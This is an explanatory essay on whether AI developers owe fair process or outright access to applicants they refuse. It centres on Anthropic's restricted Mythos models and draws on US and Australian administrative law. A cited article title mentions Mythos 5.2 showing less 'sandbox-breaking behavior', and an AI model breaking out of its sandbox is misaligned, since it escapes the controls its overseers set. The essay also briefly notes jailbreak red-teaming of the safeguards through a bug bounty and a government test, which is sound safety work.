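# Procedural and substantive duties in AI developers' decisions to release models or widen access

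## How developers decide who gets a new model

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. In 2026 leading American developers began withholding the least restricted versions of their best models from the public and choosing who could use them. Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), called this practice selective access and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. A developer might owe the people it turns away only a fair hearing, or in some cases it might owe them access as well.

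### Forms of availability

A model can be available in four main ways. Under internal use, only the developer's own staff can run it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had such a model in November 2026, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the blogger thezvi, which says that an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research referred to an unreleased internal model. Restricted access opens a model to users whom the developer has vetted, often with fewer safeguards than the public version has. General access opens it to almost anyone with an account. Under both restricted and general access, the model normally stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, but they never hold a copy of the model.

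The remaining option is to publish the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who downloads them and has the hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

A developer can reverse all of these choices except publishing the weights. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had cut off every user of two new models on June 12, after a US export-control order, and that general access would resume on July 1. In between, it trained a stricter safeguard and added it on its own side. A developer cannot withdraw or update weights that other people have copied. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Position Paper* that one bad decision to publish a model, wherever it is made, creates a risk everywhere indefinitely. The developer also no longer knows who is using the model or for what.

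Reversal has limits for hosted models too. A developer can close an account, but it cannot take back what the user has already learned, such as an unpatched flaw in someone else's software. Rivals can also copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its answers (distillation). Withdrawal also hurts people who planned around the model. Bloomberg Government, in *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), reported frustration across the cyber and technology sectors within days of the June suspension.

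### The Mythos models, April to December 2026

Anthropic used nearly all of these forms for one family of models in eight months. On April 7, 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and a programme to give selected organisations access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The company said more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

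Anthropic withheld the model because it would be valuable to attackers. Its staff had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model had also developed many working exploits without human steering, and the company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block such uses. If the people who maintain important software got the model first, they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the decision the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

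The programme had roughly 50 partners until June 2, when Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and the company estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic said it widened access because it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It still held back general release because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards.

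On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has an extra layer of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation and redirect them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. To support the release, Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had run for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to produce a whole class of harmful behaviour. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

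Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, remarked on how quickly access widened, from a handful of organisations to a public version in less than three months. The engineering may simply have succeeded at that point. But an organisation still waiting for access in May had little way of knowing how close a public version was, and the June 2 statement would not have helped much.

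Later steps loosened the restrictions by smaller amounts. In August, Anthropic let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code without giving them direct access to the model, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches through a product called Claude Security, but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic reasoned that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because malicious users can then try to steer the model towards harm.

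Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the next version, Mythos 5.1, would at first go only to a set of US organisations while the company worked with the US government on admitting others. On October 6, with *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic gave security teams a standing route to apply for Mythos-class models. The program had three tiers of increasing freedom, and existing Glasswing members moved into the highest. By November 9, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical research organisations could also apply.

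Besides safety, Anthropic considered computing capacity. It staged Fable 5's arrival on its subscription plans because it was unsure it would have enough. Axios also observed that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI, which runs a similar two-tier system, earn money from models they describe as dangerous. Prices offer only modest evidence of a commercial motive. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much per unit of text as its successor, but Mythos 5.2 costs the same as the public Fable 5.2. Any commercial advantage the restriction now brings must come from something other than higher prices, such as the large customers it attracts.

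### Who asks, and what a refusal costs them

Cyber defenders have the most obvious claim, because refusing them may leave flaws open in systems that other people depend on. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk reported in *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) that some participants in Anthropic's pilot had logged at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. It also reported that one analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen had reviewed eight live systems in 12 days, work that used to take a larger team several months. The total number of flaws is hard to interpret because Anthropic has not published how severe they were or how many have been fixed.

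The gap between Mythos and the best available alternative is a better measure of what applicants lose when they are refused access. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test on 1,829 known vulnerabilities, in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. Defenders outside the programme have to use Opus with its safeguards on, so the practical gap is wider than these figures suggest. It has still narrowed since April. The public Fable models have allowed searches for vulnerabilities since version 5.1, though they still block the writing of exploits, and Claude Security offers Mythos scans to business customers whom Anthropic has never vetted for the full model. Security companies without access could also lose business to competitors that can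 use Mythos to offer services they cannot.

How much a scientist loses by being refused a new model depends heavily on the field. In late August Anthropic told researchers in biology and chemistry that they would remain limited to its Opus models for the time being, because Fable blocked professional queries in biology and drug development. Mythos could help these researchers substantially. When outside laboratories tested proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to attach to 12 chosen targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15% in the field. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggests that other scientists lose very little. On a general test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Even in protein design, Opus 5.5 without safeguards came within three percentage points of Mythos. A biologist who is refused Mythos is therefore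 worse off mainly because of the safeguards on the public models, and a developer could relieve much of that by relaxing them for her on an older model.

Safety researchers, who study how models fail and how people might misuse them, ask for access partly for other people's benefit. Kembery and colleagues argue that these researchers need extensive access to do useful work, and that delay could be especially harmful while models are still fairly low in risk, because the findings would come too late for more dangerous successors. They had the models of 2024 in mind, and the low-risk period may be shorter than they assumed. In June Anthropic listed safety testers among the groups it planned to admit next, and outside bodies including the UK AI Security Institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. However, the two standing application routes are for security work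 and the life sciences, so researchers who want to study the model itself don't fit either very well.

Governments ask for access to defend their own networks, and a refusal leaves public services exposed just as it would a private company. The US government also helps to vet applicants, because Anthropic reviews every application for the most permissive tier of its *Cyber Verification Program* in collaboration with it. Other governments have no such role, and when a programme opens first to American organisations, they have to wait for access on a timetable they don't control.

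Whether a competitor gets access to a model can depend on what it wants the model for. Anthropic blocks attempts to distil its models, arguing that a copy could circulate without safeguards. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop their own AI models, were Glasswing launch partners, so rivals can get access when the purpose is to secure software. Blocking distillation denies a would-be copier a commercial shortcut, and it is hard to see why a developer should owe anyone that. However, it is difficult to tell whether a restriction addresses a real danger or only competition, since a developer has an obvious interest in describing competition as danger.

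Most members of the public request no special access and get Fable. The direct harm to them is that classifiers block some harmless questions. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers cautiously, and they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at the June launch. With Fable 5.2, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version. Other people's requests for access also affect the public, who benefit when a hospital's software supplier gets a tool that finds flaws in its software, and suffer if an attacker gets the same tool by posing as a supplier. Kembery and colleagues add that excessive restriction gradually concentrates power over advanced AI among those who already have access.

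### Three different refusals

"Anthropic would not give us Mythos" can describe three separate decisions, and the reasons that support one of them may be worthless for another.

When a developer refuses one applicant, it makes a judgement about that applicant. For example, a firm that tests other companies' defences may apply for an access tier and fail to convince the reviewers that it is what it claims to be. The developer has already decided that firms of this kind may use the model, so the dispute is about the facts of who the applicant is, what work it does and how well it protects its accounts. The refused firm can still use the public models and may apply again. If the refusal was a mistake, correcting it adds one user, whom the developer can remove later.

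A developer that declines to widen a programme excludes a whole class of people, even if none of them has failed a test. In May 2026, a water company with excellent security might have matched the existing Glasswing partners in every respect and still had no general application form to fill in. The reasons for refusing are largely unrelated to the applicant. The developer may lack safeguards, computing capacity or staff to vet newcomers, or it may be waiting for a government to agree. Often the developer never explicitly refuses, but an open-ended wait can have the same effect for an organisation with unpatched systems. In June, Anthropic's Dianne Penn, a head of product management, told Axios that there was no clear timeline for the broader programme.

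A refusal to release a model at all is a judgement about the model, and it applies to honest and dishonest users alike. In April, Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview to the public, and a developer that keeps a model internal withholds it from everyone outside the company. The relevant evidence is what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold and what attackers could do without it. Wrongly releasing or withholding a model affects millions of people, and nobody can correct a mistaken release once the weights are published. The choice is seldom a plain yes or no. For example, Anthropic released Fable to the public with safeguards while restricting the same underlying model under another name.

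Confusing the three leads to bad arguments on both sides. Mythos is dangerous, but telling the water company so doesn't explain why 200 other organisations may use it. Similarly, the water company's good record is a reason to give it access, but not to put the model on general sale.

The water company could complain that Anthropic gave it no form, no date and no explanation. It could also complain that Anthropic should have let it in because it met every condition that the admitted partners met. A developer could resolve the first complaint by giving applicants a prompt hearing and written reasons, and still refuse them access. The second complaint raises the question of whether developers have duties about what they decide, as well as how they decide it.

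## Duties about process and duties about outcome

A procedural duty governs how a developer makes a decision, and a developer that has fully complied with it can still decide either way. The developer might have to read an application, answer it within 30 days or explain a refusal. A substantive duty governs what the decision must be. It might require the developer to give access to every firm that meets stated conditions, or forbid it to publish a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

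### A statute about process and a statute about outcome

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) imposes a duty about process. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it. In Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Forest Service could issue a permit for a ski resort in Washington State without a complete plan for limiting the harm. As long as the agency had examined the harm properly, NEPA allowed it to approve the resort even if the resort would wipe out the entire local herd of mule deer. The Court went further in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025), a dispute over a railway for carrying oil out of Utah. It told judges to defer to agencies on how much a study has to cover, and added that a flawed study does not automatically invalidate the approval.

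Under the Endangered Species Act, by contrast, federal agencies must make sure that their actions do not jeopardise the survival of a listed species. In TVA v. Hill (1978) the Supreme Court stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, from completing the Tellico Dam, because biologists expected it to wipe out a small fish called the snail darter. The dam was nearly finished and had cost more than $100 million. A better study could not have made the dam lawful, because the Act prohibited the outcome. Supporters of the dam had to seek an exemption from Congress, which granted it in 1979.

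A developer with a duty like NEPA's would have to study how refusing access to water companies affected their security, but could then refuse them all. If its duty were like the Endangered Species Act's, it would have to give them access whenever refusing endangered the water supply.

### Five levels

Whether a duty is procedural or substantive does not determine who checks it or how closely. The table sets out five levels of protection for an applicant. At the two lowest, the developer has duties, but nobody outside the company checks whether it meets them. The three higher levels add an outside reviewer, who has more freedom to disagree with the developer at each level.

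| Level | Question | Evidence | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to consider | The developer's staff ask whether to grant the request | The application and whatever the staff look up | Grant or refusal, with no outside check |
| Consideration with published criteria, a deadline and reasons | The staff ask whether the applicant meets the criteria | The same, plus any correction the applicant sends after reading the reasons | Grant or explained refusal by a set date, with no outside check |
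| Process review | Did the developer follow the required steps? | Dates, notices and letters | An order to answer or explain, or remittal |
| Reasonableness review | Can the reasons and evidence support the decision? | The developer's file as it stood at the time | The decision stands, or remittal |
| Merits review | What is the right decision? | The file and new evidence | The reviewer confirms, changes or replaces the decision, or remits it |

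Remittal means sending a flawed decision back to the original decision-maker to make again. US lawyers call it remand.

An invented case shows what each level adds. A security contractor has permission to attack a water utility's systems to test their defences. The contractor applies for the offensive-testing tier of a restricted model, where approved users can have it write working exploits. Five weeks later, the developer replies that it cannot approve the application but gives no reasons.

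The developer's internal file does contain a reason. Two years earlier, one of the contractor's engineers had published code that exploited a flaw in a pump controller, and the employee who handled the application thought the contractor might leak the model's output. The file includes a copy of the engineer's post. According to the post, the manufacturer had already fixed the flaw and agreed to publication, but the employee's note does not mention this.

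### Duties without an outside reviewer

Under a bare duty to consider, the developer only has to look at the application and decide, which it did here. It would have breached the duty by leaving the application unopened or by rejecting every small firm without reading further. But the contractor would have received the same one-line reply in those cases, so it cannot tell whether the developer complied.

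Published criteria, a deadline and reasons fix part of this problem. US federal agencies already have a version of the duty to give reasons. Under section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how they make decisions, an agency that denies a written request must give prompt notice and briefly state its grounds. It can omit the grounds if it is confirming an earlier denial or if the denial is self-explanatory. Judge Edwards (2016), in *Alberto Ignacio Ardila Olivares v. Transportation Security Administration*, quoted an earlier ruling on the rule's purposes, which are to make agencies consider requests carefully and to let applicants point out mistakes. The Australian rules that the ACT Law Society (1989) summarised allowed people affected by a decision to request more detail, including the findings of fact and the material behind them as well as the reasons.

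If the developer gave the contractor its reasons for refusing access, that could be enough to win access. The contractor would learn that the engineer's post was the obstacle and could point the developer to the passage about the manufacturer. An employee who had simply missed that passage might well reverse the refusal. But if the developer ignores the correction or never sends reasons, the contractor has nowhere to take its complaint.

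### Process review

The U.S. Code's *Scope of review* section, part of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), lets a court compel an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. The court can also set aside a decision made without the procedure the law requires. A reviewer with only these powers over process needs very little evidence. It can compare the dates of the application and the reply, and check whether the reply gives any grounds, without knowing how the AI model works. It can order the agency to answer, but it cannot tell the agency what the answer should be.

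The contractor would win at this level because the developer gave no reasons for refusing it. The developer would then have to explain in a letter that the contractor's engineer had published exploit code, but could refuse the contractor again in the same letter.

A successful complaint about process does not always lead to a new decision. Alberto Ardila Olivares, a Venezuelan pilot, applied in 2014 to train in France to fly large US-registered aircraft. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which vets foreign trainees, rejected him in an email saying it was unable to determine that he did not pose a threat to aviation or national security. Judge Edwards found that the email broke section 555(e) because it only repeated the wording of the statute, and that the court would normally have sent the case back. But after Olivares sued, the TSA gave the court its internal file and a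 sworn statement from the official who had made the decision. The reasons were now available, so the court saw no point in sending the case back and let the refusal stand.

Edwards warned that courts might become stricter if agencies kept ignoring the rule. Still, an agency in the TSA's position loses little by sending reasons only to people who sue, and a developer could do the same. Olivares had to bring a case in a federal appeals court to find out why he had been turned down, and few applicants for a software tool would do that.

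### Reasonableness review

A reviewer at the next level reads the reasons and asks whether they can support the decision. In the United States this is called arbitrary-and-capricious review, a name taken from the wording of the APA. Justice White (1983), writing for the Supreme Court, set out the usual test in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* A decision fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooked an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. The court must not substitute its own judgment for the agency's.

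The State Farm case concerned a 1977 rule that required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts. The road-safety agency cancelled the rule in 1981. By then, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars. Owners could easily detach most of these belts, so the agency could no longer predict that many more people would wear them. Justice White, writing for the Supreme Court, objected that this doubt concerned detachable belts, and that the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, although it still believed they worked. He accepted that an agency may act under serious uncertainty, but said it must explain how the available evidence led to its choice and cannot just cite "substantial uncertainty". The industry's lawyers raised objections to an airbag rule in court, but White refused to consider them because the agency had not relied on them in making its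 decision.

The Court sent the matter back to the agency. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, noted that the agency could still cancel the whole rule if it gave a rational explanation.

This level of review could help the contractor a little. The developer's file contains evidence that the manufacturer had fixed the flaw and agreed to publication, but the employee overlooked it when writing the note. A reviewer could fairly call this evidence an important aspect of the problem and send the decision back to the developer. The developer might then reply that it has considered the evidence, but that many utilities had not yet installed the fix and that publishing the code so early showed poor judgment. Another expert might disagree, but the explanation is rational and fits the evidence, so the reviewer would have to let the refusal stand.

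Judges are even less willing to interfere when the decision is about security. Olivares argued that the TSA had relied on a suspicion of arms trafficking from nearly two decades earlier, and that the Massachusetts address it found suspicious was his brother's. The TSA had also approved him for similar training in 2011. Edwards replied that the agency had since tightened its checks. He said it only had to explain reasonably why it believed Olivares presented a risk, not show that he would do harm, and that his drug conviction and the rest of his record were enough for that. A reviewer who applied this standard would probably show similar deference to a developer that refused access to a hacking tool.

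The same standard can apply to a request that an agency make a general rule, which resembles a request to widen an access programme to a whole industry. In Massachusetts v. EPA, the U.S. Supreme Court (2007) reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal of a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court held that judges can review such refusals, though only in an "extremely limited" way. The Clean Air Act required the agency to judge whether the gases contributed to dangerous pollution. The agency had instead cited voluntary programmes, the president's negotiations with developing countries and the inefficiency of tackling climate change piecemeal. The Court said that it lacked the expertise to evaluate those policies, but that they had nothing to do with the judgment the Act required. It sent the case back without deciding whether the agency had to regulate.

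Reasonableness review therefore depends on having a standard to compare the reasons with, and sometimes there isn't one. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs in lethal injections, which it had never approved them for. The FDA declined, and the Court ruled that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, unless a statute gives guidelines for that decision. It reasoned that an agency has to choose where to spend limited resources and usually does not coerce anyone by doing nothing.

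Justice Marshall agreed with the result but not with the presumption against review. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce and defer to agencies that had chosen sensibly between priorities. His approach seems the better model for a developer's refusals, because a reviewer could at least check that the developer's reasons were genuine and relevant. Under the majority's approach, a developer could escape review by never stating what an applicant had to show.

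### Merits review

In merits review, the reviewer decides the question afresh. The Administrative Review Council, which advised the Australian government, described this in *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) as stepping into the shoes of the original decision-maker. The Council wanted decisions to be correct, meaning lawful, and preferable, meaning the best of the lawful options on the facts. The Attorney-General's Department's *Overview Administrative Review Tribunal legislation* gives the current version of the test, under which Australia's general tribunal seeks the "correct or preferable decision". If the law allows only one answer, the tribunal must give it. If several are lawful, the tribunal picks the best one, a choice that an American court would leave to the agency.

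*General conduct and procedure in the Administrative Review Tribunal* (2024), a guide by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, lists provisions that require the decision-maker to hand over its reasons and documents, and that let the tribunal exercise the decision-maker's powers. Under its governing Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), the tribunal can summon witnesses and documents. It can then affirm the decision, vary it, or set it aside. If it sets the decision aside, it can either substitute its own or send the matter back to the decision-maker with orders.

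The tribunal can also ask the decision-maker to reconsider its decision during the review. If the decision-maker misses the deadline, the Act treats it as having confirmed the decision and the review resumes, so it cannot stall the case by not responding.

Under the Merit Protection Commissioner's guidance for reviewers, *Reviewing the merits of a case*, new evidence can also lead a reviewer to a different decision, even if the reviewer accepts that the original one was correct when made.

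Merits review is the first level at which the contractor can get a different answer to its actual complaint. The reviewer could question the engineer and call the manufacturer. It could also consider changes made since the refusal, such as a ban by the contractor on its staff taking exploit code off the utility's premises. The reviewer might decide that the engineer had acted responsibly and order the developer to admit the contractor, perhaps on condition that the developer can inspect the contractor's logs. Or it might share the developer's worry and confirm the refusal, since merits review does not presume that the applicant is right.

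Developers would worry about disclosing secrets, such as how they detect malicious users. Under the Australian Act, if the federal Attorney-General certifies that disclosing a document would harm national security, the tribunal still reads it but must keep it from the applicant. A reviewer of model access could handle developers' secrets in the same way. The applicant could not then answer some of the evidence against it, so the reviewer would need enough technical skill to test that evidence without the applicant's help.

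American and Australian law respond differently to a reviewer's lack of expertise. Edwards quoted the Supreme Court saying that judges are poorly equipped to draw factual conclusions about national security, and took this as a reason to defer. The Administrative Review Council thought that even experts' findings needed checking and that a tribunal could appoint its own experts. It also disagreed that a decision is unreviewable when no statute guides it, because it thought the missing principles develop as decision-makers give reasons and reviewers examine them. A reviewer of access decisions could likewise start with a vague standard, such as responsible use, and make it more precise case by case.

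The Council considered merits review unsuitable for general rules that are not about particular people, most decisions of high political importance, and the division of a finite resource when giving a share to one applicant would take it from another. A limited budget alone did not justify exclusion. On these principles, the decision to refuse the contractor is a good candidate for merits review, because it depends on facts about one firm and admitting that firm would not take a place from anyone else. A refusal to open the programme to all water companies looks more like a general rule. If the developer refused because it was short of computing capacity, the reviewer would have to ask whether admitting this applicant would push another one out.

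Australia still treats merits review as the norm for government decisions that affect someone's interests. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Administrative decisions* (2025) refers officials to the Council's guide and notes that parliamentary committees have commented on laws that exclude merits review or excuse decision-makers from giving reasons.

### Whether reasons and criteria limit the outcome

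A duty to give reasons is procedural by the test at the start of this section, since the TSA could have given Olivares its reasons and still refused him. But in practice the duty may discourage some refusals. A developer that turned the contractor down because a large customer disliked it would have to admit this or invent another reason, and inventing one is risky if a reviewer can read the file.

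A duty to give reasons becomes stronger when only certain reasons count. After Massachusetts v. EPA, the EPA could not refuse to regulate greenhouse gases on the grounds of diplomacy or a preference for voluntary schemes. To refuse, it had to find that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or reasonably explain why it could not or would not decide whether they did. If the facts leave no permitted reason for saying no, a duty to give a permitted reason has the same effect as a duty to say yes.

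A developer that publishes its criteria is still free to choose them, but a duty to follow them may limit the outcome, depending on their wording. Suppose the developer promises on its website to admit any firm with a verified identity, written permission from the owner of the systems it tests, and secure accounts. The contractor has all three. Refusing the contractor over an old blog post would violate the developer's own criteria, so even a reviewer who checks only compliance with them would have to decide in the contractor's favor. If the list also includes a history of responsible conduct, the developer can refuse the contractor on that ground. And if the website says only that firms without secure accounts are ineligible, the developer must refuse those firms but never has to accept any applicant.

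The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in Heckler. It compared the drug law in that case, which only authorised officials to investigate, with a labour law that required the government to sue if it found probable cause that a union election had broken the rules. Judges could review a refusal to sue under the labour law because it stated when officials had to act. The prisoners in Heckler also relied on an FDA policy statement that described the agency as obligated to investigate certain drug uses, but the Court thought its language too vague, and the rule it was attached to had never come into force.

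A developer that wants to keep its freedom therefore has a reason to write loose criteria, and it can usually rewrite strict ones. American agencies face some limits on changing their rules. The Supreme Court held in State Farm that an agency reversing an existing rule must explain itself more fully than one that never acted. A similar rule for developers would make it harder to withdraw access, or to tighten criteria that firms had relied on, than to refuse access initially.

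### Public bodies and private developers

All of these rules bind public bodies. The APA applies to agencies, meaning authorities of the US government. Its definition of agency action includes a denial or a failure to act, but only by an agency. Australia's tribunal reviews decisions that legislation places under its jurisdiction. If a private developer sends the contractor a one-line refusal, neither system gives the contractor a right to reasons or to a fresh decision.

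Rules written for agencies would need more than a change of wording to work for developers. An agency gets its powers from a statute, and a court can compare the agency's reasons with that statute. The EPA lost because the Clean Air Act specified which question it had to answer. A company can normally choose its customers for any reason that the law does not forbid, and no statute states what an access programme is for. A reviewer would therefore have no standard for judging a refusal, which is the difficulty the Court saw in Heckler.

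A legislature could supply the standard and the reviewer, and some laws already restrict refusals by private companies in other industries. A developer could also bind itself by contract. It would have to put the promise in its application terms, because a refused applicant never becomes a customer and may have no other agreement with the company. The contract would also have to make the reviewer's decision binding and give the reviewer access to the developer's file, since a private reviewer cannot summon anyone.

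Without a statute or a contract, the case for review has to rest on a moral argument that some developers now hold power similar enough to an agency's to justify it. The contractor could point out that the refusal leaves a public water system less well tested, and that no other supplier may offer an equivalent model. The developer could reply that it built the model with its own money and will get the blame if someone misuses it. It could add that withholding its own product coerces nobody, much as the Court said of the FDA's inaction. The contractor would then have to show that serious dependence on a product can create duties for the company that controls it. It would also have to explain what access to the model is meant to achieve, so that a reviewer could tell relevant reasons for refusing from irrelevant ones.

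## What fair, timely and open consideration requires

A developer that answers to no outside reviewer can still bind itself to a fair procedure, but applicants can only tell whether it keeps its promise if the promise consists of specific acts. "We consider every application carefully" is too vague to check. A more useful promise is to publish the criteria, say who decides and keep those people free of conflicts of interest, answer by a deadline, give reasons, let applicants correct errors, have someone new reconsider a refusal on request, and publish statistics.

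### The parts of a procedural duty

Good criteria let an applicant predict the decision before applying. They state what evidence the developer accepts, and whether meeting every condition guarantees admission or only makes the applicant eligible. In the earlier example, a developer turned away a security contractor because one of the contractor's engineers had once published exploit code. The contractor would want to know in advance whether the developer considers past publications by an applicant's staff.

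Applicants should know which team decides, but not the names of its members, whom an attacker could bribe or threaten. The team should have no stake in the answer. A salesperson on commission would lean towards approval, and a product manager whose tool competes with the applicant's would lean towards refusal. Even conscientious employees have a reason to refuse doubtful cases, whichever department they work in. If an approved user causes a disaster, the newspapers will name the developer, but if a water utility suffers an attack that the model could have prevented, probably nobody will trace it to a refusal months earlier.

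A deadline needs a starting point and a consequence for missing it. If the clock starts only when the application is complete, the developer can keep restarting it by asking another question. Automatically approving applications left undecided at the deadline would be reckless for a hacking tool, because attackers could flood the reviewers with applications and wait for the deadline to pass. The developer could more safely give the applicant access to a less dangerous tier in the meantime, or treat the silence as a refusal so that the applicant can ask for reconsideration.

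Reasons for a refusal have to be specific enough for the applicant to answer. Alberto Olivares was told by email only that the TSA could not rule out a threat, so he had nothing to dispute. Ideally, applicants can respond to a draft decision before a refusal takes effect. Letting them reapply later is a poor substitute if they never learn what went wrong, since they will probably submit the same application.

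An employee who has refused an application has a reason to defend that decision, so an employee new to the case should reconsider it, preferably forming a view of the file before reading the first employee's note. This internal review is still much weaker than merits review by an outsider, because both employees share the company's incentives.

Published statistics can reveal patterns that no single applicant can see. For each tier, a developer could publish how many applications it received and approved, how long the slowest tenth took, and how often it reversed a refusal, with separate figures for small firms and foreign ones. These numbers are easy to misread. A high approval rate may mean lax checks, or criteria so clear that weak applicants don't apply. A reversal rate near zero may mean accurate first decisions, or a review that is only a formality. The developer could learn more by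 giving a random sample of files to a second employee who doesn't know the first decision. If the two employees disagree on a fifth of the files, the outcome depends heavily on who reads the application, although the disagreement rate doesn't show who was right.

### Accountability for reasonableness

An influential account of fair procedure for decisions like these comes from health care. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, studied how American health insurers chose which new treatments to pay for. An insurer that refuses a costly treatment may be saving money for other patients or for its shareholders, and the patient cannot easily tell which. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997) and later in the book *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002), Daniels and Sabin proposed a standard that they called accountability for reasonableness. It has four conditions:

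- Publicity: the insurer makes its decisions, and the reasons for them, open to everyone.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting a population's varied health needs with limited resources. Fair-minded people, in this sense, look for terms that they can justify to each other.
- Revision: patients and doctors can challenge a decision, and the insurer can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
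- Enforcement: the insurer's own rules or a public regulator ensure that it meets the other three conditions.

Most of the seven parts above belong under publicity or revision, and none belongs under relevance. Suppose a developer announced that it would admit only companies that spent $10 million a year with it. It could do all seven things by applying this rule impartially within two days, explaining it politely to everyone it turned away, reconsidering on request and publishing the totals.

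The relevance condition is meant to exclude rules like that one, and it also excludes some complaints. Daniels and Sabin thought that a patient could not object to a limit merely because it disadvantaged him, since every limit disadvantages somebody. He would have a relevant objection if the limit left him worse off than anyone would have to be under a workable alternative.

Critics object that a fair process cannot settle what counts as a relevant reason. Daniels himself had pointed out in *Rationing Fairly* (1993) that people disagree about how much priority the sickest patients should get, and about when small benefits to many outweigh a large benefit to a few. Access programmes raise the same questions. A developer with enough staff to vet 50 more applicants could choose 50 large banks, which serve the most people, or 50 rural water utilities, which have the fewest other defences. A fair-minded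 person could argue for either. If "fair-minded" means willing to accept the right reasons, somebody has already decided which reasons are right, and the process adds little. If it describes only an attitude, fair-minded people may never agree, or may agree on something unjust. The bioethicist Annette Rid asked in *Justice and Procedure* (2009) whether the process makes decisions fair, as Daniels claimed, or only legitimate.

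Daniels and Sabin reply that general principles of justice rule out some options, such as racial discrimination, but are too coarse to settle the choice between the banks and the utilities. Since somebody has to choose despite the disagreement, a procedure that both sides can accept is better than letting one side impose its own principle. Daniels and Sabin also expected decisions to accumulate like case law. An insurer that has paid for one patient's last-chance treatment must do the same for the next similar patient or explain the difference, so its commitments become more definite over time.

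This seems right for questions like choosing between banks and utilities, but the reply fits an insurer better than an AI developer. An insurer's members pay into a common fund and want it to meet their health needs, which gives them a shared purpose for judging relevance. A developer's applicants have no common fund, and the company may want safety, revenue or influence. The developer can narrow this gap by stating a purpose. Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders a head start. For that purpose, an applicant's skill at finding flaws and the security of its accounts are relevant, but the size of its contract is not. A developer should therefore publish a programme's purpose along with its criteria, although no procedure can show that it chose the right purpose.

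### Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has been the standing route for security teams since October 2026 and has detailed entry rules. It has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, Red Team Access covers authorised simulated attacks, and Specialized Access covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

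Anthropic lists the evidence that each kind of applicant needs. A firm that tests other companies' defences can support a Red Team application with a single proof in its own name, such as a recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. The contractor could assemble this file in an afternoon. But Anthropic says that fitting one of its descriptions doesn't guarantee approval, and the contractor couldn't tell from the list that its engineer's old post might count against it. The contractor would also need separate approval to use the model on a client's systems.

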